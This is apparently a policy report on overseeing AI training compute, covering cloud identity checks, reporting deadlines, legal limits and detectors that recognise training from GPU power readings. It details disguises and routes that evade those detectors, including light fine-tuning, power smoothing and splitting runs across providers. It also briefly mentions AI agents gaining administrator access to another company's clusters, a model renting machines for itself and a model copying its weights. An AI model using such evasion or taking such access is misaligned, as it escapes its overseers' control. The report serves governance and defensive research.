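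President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left in place Executive Order 13984, which dates from his first term. A March 2026 notice continuing the national emergency over foreign hacking lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency and records the revocation of 14110 (Federal Register, 2026). The proposed rule seems not to have advanced past the comment period. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes it as not yet enacted, and the last event in Digital Policy Alert's timeline is the end of the comment period.

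| US measure | What it was meant to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Have cloud providers verify foreign customers | Listed in March 2026 under the continuing emergency |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Add reports on foreign customers' AI training, initially above 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department rule, January 2024 | Put both duties into effect | Proposed; comments closed in April 2024 |

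The department could probably still finish the part of the rule about identity checks, which rests on the 2021 order, but the order that supported the part about AI training is no longer in force.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and uses it to define the "frontier models" whose developers have safety duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both laws put these duties on the model's developer, so they don't require a cloud provider to find out who is renting its chips. Lu (2025) reports in *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) that recent policy discussions suggest China may also be considering measures based on computing power.

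Export controls could also lead to identity checks. When Heim and Egan wrote in December 2023, US rules restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress that July would have prohibited such rentals. Heim and Egan preferred to block only named organisations of concern, and only above the threshold. They pointed out that a provider can end remote access at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

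The government has since considered much broader controls on the chips themselves. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world.

### Deadlines in days

If the 2024 rule had taken effect, its deadlines would have been too long to stop a fast training run. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training, counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of it. If the customer had rented the machines through a foreign reseller, the report could have taken 30 days to reach the Commerce Department. The department could then have asked for more information, and the provider would have had another 15 days to supply it.

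The government could also have imposed "special measures" restricting or prohibiting accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a particular country. These measures were aimed at malicious hacking in general. The introduction to the rule says they would take effect after 30 days, but the text of the rule gives providers at least 180 days.

The table shows how much of a 10^26 run would be complete at each deadline. It assumes that time is counted from the start of training, that the provider uses all the time allowed, and that the department responds on the same day.

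| Step | Day | Run on 100,000 chips | Run on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider reports its own customer | 15 | 52% complete | 5% complete |
| Provider forwards a reseller's report | 30 | finished | 10% complete |
| Provider answers questions about its own customer | 30 | finished | 10% complete |
| Provider must apply a special measure | 180 | finished | 62% complete |

The first report could arrive earlier than this, because signing a contract to train a large model would count as a transaction. If the machines became available a month later, the report would be due before training began. But the reporting provisions did not require the provider to wait for an answer or pause the work.

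Rules on reporting AI incidents set deadlines of hours or days. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another machine.

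Rules like these can take years to come into force. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. As of August 2025, the agency responsible did not expect to finish the detailed rule until May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025).

All these reporting deadlines run from when somebody discovers the incident, so they don't shorten the time to detection. They do little to shorten the response time either, because the company that files the report also controls the machines and can stop them without waiting for an official. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, so a report filed within 72 hours would have come too late to prevent that, though it might still have warned the next target.

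### What an identity check does for the timing test

KYC works mainly before any unauthorised use starts. A customer who has to name the company's owners may give up, and the provider can refuse one who cannot or will not name them, so there is no unauthorised use to detect. Egan and Heim mention an AI model that tries to rent more machines for itself, which would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

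KYC can also shorten the response. A provider that sees a suspicious job can telephone the person responsible for it, who may be able to explain the job or stop it. The records also show which other accounts belong to the same customer, so the provider can suspend them together. That would have helped with a customer like Parks, who was using a new account within a day of a suspension. This assumes that the provider checks new customers against those it has expelled and that the second identity is not a convincing fake.

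Between these two moments, KYC contributes little. A verified customer's machines do not reveal what they are doing any more clearly than an unverified customer's, so somebody still has to notice the problem from the usage, the telemetry or a complaint. The value of the check therefore depends on the kind of misuse:

| Kind of misuse | Could KYC prevent it? | Could KYC speed up the response? |
|---|---|---|
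| Hijacked account | No, because the real owner has passed the check | Yes, if the provider has a working contact for the owner |
| Account opened by fraud | Sometimes | Yes, by linking the fraudster's accounts |
| Stolen key for a hosted model | No | Yes, by the same contact details |
| Lab's own agent | No | Only if an outside provider or victim needs to find the lab |

The 2024 rule would have been weaker against fraud than the table suggests, because it required verification only for foreigners. Parks lived in Nebraska, so the rule probably would not have required a provider to verify him. Ho Jun Jia was a citizen of Singapore, but he allegedly used the identity of a real person in California, so a provider might have taken him for an American and skipped verification. The department seems to have seen this problem, since it asked whether the information it wanted providers to collect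 would let them tell foreign customers from others.

### Encryption and the US Constitution

Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google limit their own access to customers' data. All three offer encryption for stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep the keys, so that the provider cannot read the data. All three sell *confidential computing*, in which the hardware shields data even while a program is using it. Amazon's and Microsoft's policies also restrict their access, while Google's terms are less explicit.

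A provider can still add up chip-hours, which is all that Egan and Heim's threshold requires. Verifying the customer's stated use of the chips is harder. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its GPUs are connected, which the customer has to specify in the order anyway.

The 2024 rule could have demanded more, because it applied to models whose capabilities might help hackers. Lu argues that a provider could hardly judge a model's capabilities without examining the model or its training data. This problem would largely disappear if the department defined such models by the amount of computing used to train them, an option the proposed rule mentions.

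The US Constitution may also limit what the government can require. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally apply to private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can count as its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it searched for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report such images if it found them but did not require it to look. Lu concludes that a duty to report training runs the provider already knows about would probably be acceptable on the same grounds. A duty to search customers' encrypted data would be much more doubtful.

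Records of chip-hours probably have no Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the telephone company records them for its own business. A cloud provider's usage and payment records are similar. Encrypted data is more like the contents of a locked box, and Lu expects courts to protect it, but they have not settled the question. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not by itself create a right to privacy.

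Two federal appeals courts have held that officials may need a warrant to open a customer's file that a provider's software has flagged but no employee has viewed, because opening it goes beyond the company's own search. Two others have disagreed. If courts applied the stricter view to training jobs, an automatic alert might reach the government within seconds, but officials might have to wait for a warrant before examining the data. The provider could still suspend the account at once under its own terms of service.

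Lu also raises the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. She expects courts to allow a duty to report plain facts, such as the number of chips and the dates of a training run. Requiring a provider to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes is legally riskier, because the answer is partly a matter of opinion. An order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would be riskier still. Apple fought such an order in 2016, when the FBI wanted to get into a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts resolved the question.

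These arguments are compatible with requiring an identity check combined with a usage threshold, but they make it much harder to require inspections that would show what a small job is doing. Lu acknowledges that staying within the safer limits has a drawback, since the information that is easiest to collect may not be the best indicator of danger.

### Cost and privacy

The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, opposed the proposed 2024 rule, expressing "grave concerns" about its effect on a wide range of companies and on internet users who value data privacy. To verify foreign customers, a provider would have to collect personal details from everybody, and thieves could steal those records. The proposed rule did, however, require providers to restrict access to the records and to offer a remedy to honest customers who failed the check.

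The department was very unsure how much the rule would cost, partly because it did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It estimated that the rule would affect 25 to 1,837 firms, and that the identity checks would cost them $78,000 to $72 million a year in total, on top of the cost of designing and updating the procedures. It assumed that checking each new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, and that each firm would have only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year.

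That assumption looks far too low for a service with free accounts. The PurpleUrchin group alone opened more than 100,000 accounts on Heroku, and checking that many at $39 each would cost about $3.9 million. Morin put the cost of a free GitHub account at $15 a month, so the check would cost more than two months of the service. A provider facing these costs might well stop offering free trials to foreign customers. That would have ended PurpleUrchin's method, but it would also have taken away a service that many honest programmers use.

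Egan and Heim's threshold avoids most of this expense, since only a few companies train models that large. They would also accept a light check for all customers combined with a thorough one above the threshold. Only the light check would affect thieves who fine-tune models and people who run unauthorised copies. It would also account for most of the cost and be easier to pass with false information.

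### False identities and providers elsewhere

When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents predicted that identity checks would fail because malicious customers know how to avoid them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but called the proposed measures ineffective. A customer can use stolen documents, hide behind a shell company or buy an account that somebody else has already verified, and an attacker who hijacks an existing account avoids the check.

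The department left out any duty to verify national identity numbers because it considered this too burdensome, which made forgery somewhat easier. Egan and Heim's check asks for a government identification number for each key person and owner. They also want the government to do its own spot checks, which would be practical as long as few customers need that much computing.

A false identity is more likely to get past the checks for a small job than for a large one. A customer who wants 100,000 connected chips has to negotiate a contract, show where the money comes from and maintain the false identity for weeks, while one who wants eight chips for a day may need only a plausible document and a working payment card.

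A customer can also divide a large run among several providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, but competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell one another. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

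Heim and Egan also propose a survey of smaller customers, in which providers would tell the government every six months how much computing they supply to each region. A sudden rise in one country might reveal that customers there were splitting up their work. But a run on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, so several could start and finish between two surveys.

Customers can also avoid the rules by renting machines abroad. The 2024 rule would not have covered foreign companies or the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run. Only a minority of these contain AI chips, so fewer are suitable, though the number is unknown.

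Egan and Heim reply that American companies own most of the large data centres, so even a domestic rule would have wide effects at first. In the longer term, they recommend agreements with other governments, modelled on the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. As a last resort, the United States could refuse to export chips to countries that did not take part. That might deter a government from hosting a huge secret cluster, but it would have little effect on a small provider that already owns its chips and is willing to rent out eight of them without checking who the customer is.

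## Recognising training from power and hardware readings

A provider may know who a customer is without knowing what the customer's machines are doing. It could find out by inspecting the code or data, but privacy commitments and unsettled law make this difficult. Power draw, temperature and similar readings do not expose the content of a job. In 2026, several researchers found that such readings are usually enough to recognise training, provided nobody tries to hide it.

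### Why training leaves a trace

Training and inference both begin with the forward pass, which produces the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out the corrections to the weights, and an update, which applies them. As counted earlier, the forward pass takes two operations per weight and the backward pass takes four, so training uses about three times as much computation per token as inference, and roughly three times as much energy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that nobody can change the weights without this extra computation and energy.

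However, a chip running inference may draw as much power as one that is training if it processes three times as many tokens, and a power meter does not measure the number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 variants of non-training work on one type of GPU, choosing cases that might be confused with training. In 35% of them, the balance between calculation and memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

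On a single chip, power dips briefly when training updates the model's weights, because the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, while the forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the most useful feature for recognising training.

Power use in large training runs also follows a slower cycle. Thousands of GPUs each process their own share of the data, exchange the resulting corrections, and then start the next step together. Their power use drops each time they switch from calculating to communicating. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power use may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Smaller jobs show these swings too. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility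 Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports that they became more pronounced as more machines shared the fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model.

The cycle often repeats about once a second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that take as long as tens of seconds. Electricity companies can detect the cycle from outside the data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) mentions a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion, which contained a data-centre cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, that at first looked like a stability problem in the grid.

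### Three places to take the readings

The easiest readings to collect come from inside the GPU. Recent Nvidia GPUs report how busy they are, how much memory and power they use, their temperature and clock speeds, and the flow of data in and out. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the jobs.

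Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 figures for each, including averages, swings and repeating patterns. Their detector is a *random forest* of 400 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on those figures. The trees vote on whether a window shows training. On runs it had not learned from, the detector was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training, and its false-positive rate was the 3.06% mentioned earlier. After learning from eight GPU models, it was over 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on the ninth.

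Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even though it had not been trained on the models in the test. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower probe might also work.

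An inspector may find it easier to put one meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested building-level detection on simulated data because companies keep their facility measurements private. They took the training part of their simulation from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and wrote the inference part themselves. Simulated power fell by about 30% in each communication phase, far less than the drops *EasyRider* describes, so the signal in a real facility could be stronger.

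The rhythm varies slightly because every step waits for the slowest GPU. A detector that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those whose pace drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves. The method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Its false-alarm rate was 1% per window, measured on simulated facilities that ran inference in place of the main training run.

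The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Existing equipment may be too slow for this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a real cluster in which the racks' power supplies average their readings over a full second, and the operator logs the results only every few seconds.

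### How soon an alarm could come

Rahman and Tajdari's detector was almost as accurate with five-second windows (98.15%) as with 30-second ones (98.21%), even though each five-second window contained only about five values of each reading.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the delay directly, again with a current probe on an H200. His monitor learns the current that the GPU draws during declared work and flags anything different, without learning what training looks like. In this experiment, the declared work was one small language model processing requests or standing idle. The monitor examines a new, overlapping five-second window every second and raises an alarm when it flags three out of five successive windows.

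Kimpson hid 188 stretches of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the inference. The monitor caught all of them. When a stretch triggered a new alarm, the alarm came a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. That is too little data to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour when the GPU is busy.

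A few seconds hardly matter for a fine-tuning job that lasts a day. If a detector like this worked reliably in a data centre, nearly all of the delay would come from people reading the alarm, deciding whether it is genuine and stopping the job.

The monitor also needs a reference recording of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left prompt processing, one part of inference, out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. In a separate check, the monitor used a short reference from a single day and wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A lab could keep recordings of its own routine jobs up to date, but a cloud provider could hardly do this for thousands of customers who start new kinds of work without notice.

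### What a disguise costs

Someone training a model without permission may disguise the job as something else. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the detector to recognise them, trying 20 families of disguise in all. After retraining on a disguise, the detector recognised it every time. When the detector had not been trained on a family and the evader had not studied how it worked, it still recognised 95% of the disguised training on average.

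In the fifth round, the evader could study the detector's internals. Some of the resulting disguises initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on examples from that round, the detector caught 43–87% of the training hidden by disguises it had not seen. The lowest rate, 43%, was for a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide. The detector caught at least 99.6% of it under every multi-GPU disguise, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data, which gives the detector more evidence.

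Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 further recordings with four disguises. Their detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even when it had not learned from the disguise it was tested on. The fourth, which again used light fine-tuning, reduced detection to 48–88%, depending on the model. An additional rule raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new disguise.

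The four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A fine-tuning job that normally takes a day would take about 33 to 78 hours, which gives the provider more time to notice it by other means.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in total, against their simulated facility meter. The meter still detected at least 95% of the training windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective kind of disguise required more computation because the model learned less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues measured the increase by training a small language model with 30 million weights. One version needed 267% more computation than normal training to reach the same result, and hid 55% of the five-minute windows. A refined version hid up to 73% of windows and needed 93% more computation, or 81% more after careful tuning. Continuous observation still exposed at least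 87% of the runs within a day.

Nobody knows whether the 93% also applies to the largest models. If it did, a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips would take about 56 days instead of 29 and, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost $268 million instead of $139 million.

| Experiment | Where the readings came from | Undisguised training | Hardest unfamiliar disguise | Price of that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
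| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected | Not given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected | 34–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% detected | 27% of windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computation |

These drawbacks matter only if there is no easier way to hide the training, and there may be one when the readings come from a facility meter. The operators of the 100-megawatt cluster smoothed its power draw to protect the electricity grid, which completely removed the pulses from training. The smoothing reduced the performance of the training jobs by less than 3%. The operators were not trying to deceive anybody, but a company that wanted to hide training could install the same smoothing and give the same reason.

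Kimpson and colleagues list power smoothing among the methods they did not test. They suggest placing a meter between the chips and any battery or similar store that does the smoothing. This would not help where the chips' power draw is itself smooth, as in that cluster. A probe on a single GPU might still detect the training there, since it relies on much faster changes in the current.

### Thousands of false alarms from 35 GPUs

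A single GPU produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day, so 35 GPUs, which is fewer than five eight-GPU machines, produce about 100,000. If none of these GPUs were training, Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% would still result in about 3,060 false alarms a day. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take 510 hours of work a day.

If one of the GPUs did an hour of forbidden training, the detector would flag about 119 of the 120 windows from that training, but fewer than 4% of the day's alarms would be real. Requiring stronger evidence for each flag would reduce false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to tolerate more false alarms than a provider, which would worry more about disturbing paying customers.

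Looking at several windows together is a better remedy, at least in principle. The 119 real alarms all come from one GPU within an hour. If the false alarms were scattered at random, a GPU with no real alarms would have only three or four false ones in that time, and a rule that required 60 flagged windows in an hour would separate the two cases almost perfectly.

But successive windows are not independent, because they usually show the same job. A program that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it a minute later. In an extreme case, the detector might spend all day flagging one GPU that isn't being used for training, and hardly ever flag the other 34. This would produce about as many false alarms as if they were scattered at random, and watching for longer would only make the mistaken alarm look more convincing. The 3.06% figure alone does not show which case is closer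 to reality.

Kimpson and colleagues found several innocent activities that could cause such persistent errors: a non-AI program with a training-like rhythm, a cycle caused by the hardware's power control, and an AI service whose requests came in regular bursts. Three detectors classified at least 97% of the simulated recordings of these activities as training. Staff would need to investigate each persistent false alarm only once, because they could then add its cause to a list of known exceptions, as physicists do with interference in gravitational-wave searches. However, an operator who knew the list could try to make training look like one of the exceptions.

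Missed detections also tend to persist, since a disguise that works in one window is likely to work in the next. This affected the results for the simulated facility. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window and 288 five-minute windows in a day, about 94% of innocent facilities would be flagged at least once a day if the windows were independent. An inspector who acted on single flagged windows would therefore investigate nearly every innocent facility.

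Kimpson and colleagues used a test that accumulates evidence over successive five-minute windows. For each window, it calculates *p*, roughly the share of simulated training-free windows that look at least as much like training, and converts it to a factor of 1/(2√p). If only 1% of the training-free windows look as suspicious, the factor is 5. A completely ordinary window, with *p* at 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7. The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with a factor of 5 would trigger the alarm after 25 minutes, because 5^5 is 3,125.

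The factors average about 1 in an innocent facility, so their product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the test continues. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

Against the most effective disguise, the test exposed 44% of runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. Some runs escaped for a whole day because each run kept the same basic pace throughout, and at some paces the detector flagged only 1–7% of windows, hardly more than in an innocent facility. Nearly all of these runs would have escaped the test indefinitely. A real facility's false alarms could also persist for weeks, which would weaken the one-in-1,000 guarantee. An inspector would therefore have to set the threshold using that facility's own records.

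### Whose readings to trust

If the suspect is a cloud tenant, the provider can collect the GPU's built-in readings directly. If the suspect owns the machines, these readings are much less reliable evidence, because the owner could invent them or replay readings recorded during innocent work.

When an outsider is checking the owner, Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that prevents anyone from altering the readings, signs them so that nobody can replace them on the way to the inspector, and verifies the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant connections and verified software needed for this do not yet exist. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Saleh K. explores timing measurements as an alternative, which might reveal how heavily a GPU is working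 even when an inspector trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it.

An inspector's own probe does not rely on the owner's software, but somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require a continuous presence on the site. For a monitor like Kimpson's, the inspector must also make sure that nobody trains while it records the permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one disguised run completely and gave no sign of a problem. He recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training that closely resembles the permitted work, because it may still catch obvious training after it has stopped catching disguised training.

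Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimated that, in the worst case, a power meter on A100 GPUs could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. An inspector who could repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions could reduce this to about 6%. A meter alone therefore could not show that a run had stayed below a threshold such as 10^26 operations.

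All the measurements used small equipment. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight GPUs in one machine, and the two experiments with current probes used one GPU each. The facility results depend on how closely the simulation matches a real building, especially the inference part, which nobody has checked against measurements. The facility meter searches for cycles that repeat about every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss a run with slower cycles unless the inspector widened the search.

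The evidence is strongest for multi-GPU jobs. Billing records show that a customer used thousands of chips for a month, but not whether they trained a model or answered requests, which a detector could help determine. For a fine-tuning job on one GPU, billing records reveal very little and the detector is easier to fool.

### Recognising forbidden training

A correct detection shows that somebody is training a model, but not whether they have permission. On a cloud service for AI companies, training is much of what customers pay for. If 1,000 jobs were training and one was unauthorised, a perfect detector of training would flag all 1,000, including the 999 legitimate ones. The false alarms already described, which concern jobs that are not training, would add to these.

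To identify the unauthorised job, the provider would need to know what each machine is for, perhaps from project labels like those Google Cloud recommends for spotting cryptocurrency miners. Any training in a project labelled as inference only would be a reason to contact the customer, but this check would miss a thief using a project where training is normal.

Kimpson's monitor comes closer to detecting unauthorised use because it reports any work that the operator has not declared. That includes harmless work such as a scientific calculation, so he compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

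A detector for training would also be unsuitable for finding an unauthorised copy of a finished model, because the copy would be running inference, as permitted copies do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers put more computation into inference and the methods used for each converge.

### Do providers use such detectors?

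No cloud provider appears to have announced that it uses such a detector to find unauthorised training, and none of the four experiments reports such a use. Providers do have much of the data they would need. In the 100-megawatt cluster, for example, a control system records the power use of the electrical equipment every second, but does so to prevent overloads.

Electricity companies already use power readings to detect theft. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, describes how BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, compared readings at different points in its network to find where cannabis growers were stealing electricity. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. This method finds unexplained consumption, so it would not reveal training on machines whose power use is expected.

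A cloud provider could first run a detector on the readings it already collects and count the false alarms, without acting on any alarm. It would also have to decide how much to publish. Customers might want to know that it monitors their jobs, and researchers could learn from the detector's error rates. But the evaders who did best against Rahman and Tajdari's detector were those who could study its internals, so a provider has a good reason to keep the details secret. The lack of announcements is therefore only weak evidence that no provider runs a detector.

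## Training split between providers or moved out of the cloud

A detector only works on machines it has readings from. A developer who wanted to avoid notice could therefore split a training run between cloud providers, or stop using them altogether.

*Compute structuring* means dividing a training run between providers so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold. If a rule applied from 10^26 operations and a developer divided a run of that size equally among five providers, each would correctly record 2 × 10^25 and have nothing to report, and only the developer would know the total. Investigators already use the word "structuring" for a similar practice in banking. US banks must report large cash deposits to the government, so some customers have long made several smaller deposits instead, often at different banks.

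### Adding up the pieces

A developer can split a training run between cloud providers by training at one for a while, saving the partly trained weights and continuing at the next. It can also use several providers at once, training a copy of the model at each on different data and periodically exchanging updates between the copies. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect this splitting by combining records they mostly keep already.

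These two methods produce very different traffic. Dividing the run in time requires only one transfer at each change of provider. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is at least 140 gigabytes, which could look like a customer downloading results. Copies that train at the same time have to keep communicating. In ordinary training, they would exchange about as much data after every step as the model contains. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to stand out even if the developer reduces it a thousandfold, because it would still be large and occur at regular intervals.

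In their scheme, a provider first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 per job, so that even a hundredth of a run at the threshold would attract attention. At the speed and price used in earlier examples, a job of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 chips 29 days and cost about $1.4 million.

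Next, somebody adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together, as do simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

The speed limit is meant to catch a developer who moves quickly from one provider to the next. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone staying below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 operations, that is roughly 2,000 to 2,600 chips. A developer who rented 100,000 chips for seven hours at a time would keep each job at about 10^24 operations but run at about 40 times the speed limit.

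### Assumptions about the providers

Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on reasoning through these cases and did not test the method on providers' records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that these providers record the necessary figures and know their customers, and that they share this information with one another or a regulator. They also assume that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated model.

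The assumption about identity matters most when the developer splits the run into stages done one after another. The method starts from a list of one customer's jobs, so a developer who used a different shell company at each provider would appear as several customers with one modest job each. There would be little network traffic between the jobs to show that they were connected. The cryptocurrency miner Charles Parks had multiple accounts at a single provider, which failed to link them, and linking accounts across companies would be harder.

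The method cannot work until somebody collects the providers' records and adds them up, and so far providers share little of what is needed. Seferis and Fist consider sharing the records technically easy and see the main obstacle as political, since governments in several regions would have to agree on a procedure.

The providers must also tell training from other work. Seferis and Fist make this easier by accepting false alarms. They argue that few customers rent enough chips to trigger one and that an unnecessary inspection does limited harm. This is reasonable for jobs on thousands of chips, and training on several GPUs was the hardest kind to disguise in the experiments with hardware readings. But a company that used 5,000 chips to answer users' requests would exceed the speed limit every day without training anything. A provider would need a reliable way to clear such customers, or inspectors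 would keep returning to the same large AI companies.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if developers learned to train a model in separate parts that hardly communicate. Researchers have trained parts of small models independently and combined them at the end, but it is unclear whether this would work for a frontier model.

### Training over slow connections

Seferis and Fist supported their argument by pointing out that published experiments with reduced communication had used four servers of eight chips each to train models with up to a billion weights. Larger experiments have since weakened that part of their case. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that start-ups have trained models with around 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents, using typical internet connections. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1,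 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues conclude that such methods make simultaneous structuring much more feasible, and that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a larger example, Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights that participants trained over the internet. It matched the quality of Meta's older Llama-2-70B. Training it took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, only about one two-hundredth of 10^26.

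To estimate what larger runs would need, Rahman built a simulator based on published experiments. He assumed the developer owned many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia data-centre chips. This limit comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would require owners to register anything larger. He also assumed that the sites had ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and that training could take up to two years.

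| Operations | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations needed for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Training with 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 costs more than 120 times as much. With so many sites, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging their corrections wastes much of the work. Each site also has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. The developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a single cluster could match with about a fifth of the computation.

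These estimates become less reliable as the runs get larger. The experiments behind the main efficiency figures used at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times as many. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator and assumed connections ten times as fast. He estimated that 10^26 operations would require 298 sites, a sixteenth of Rahman's figure, under a similar size limit.

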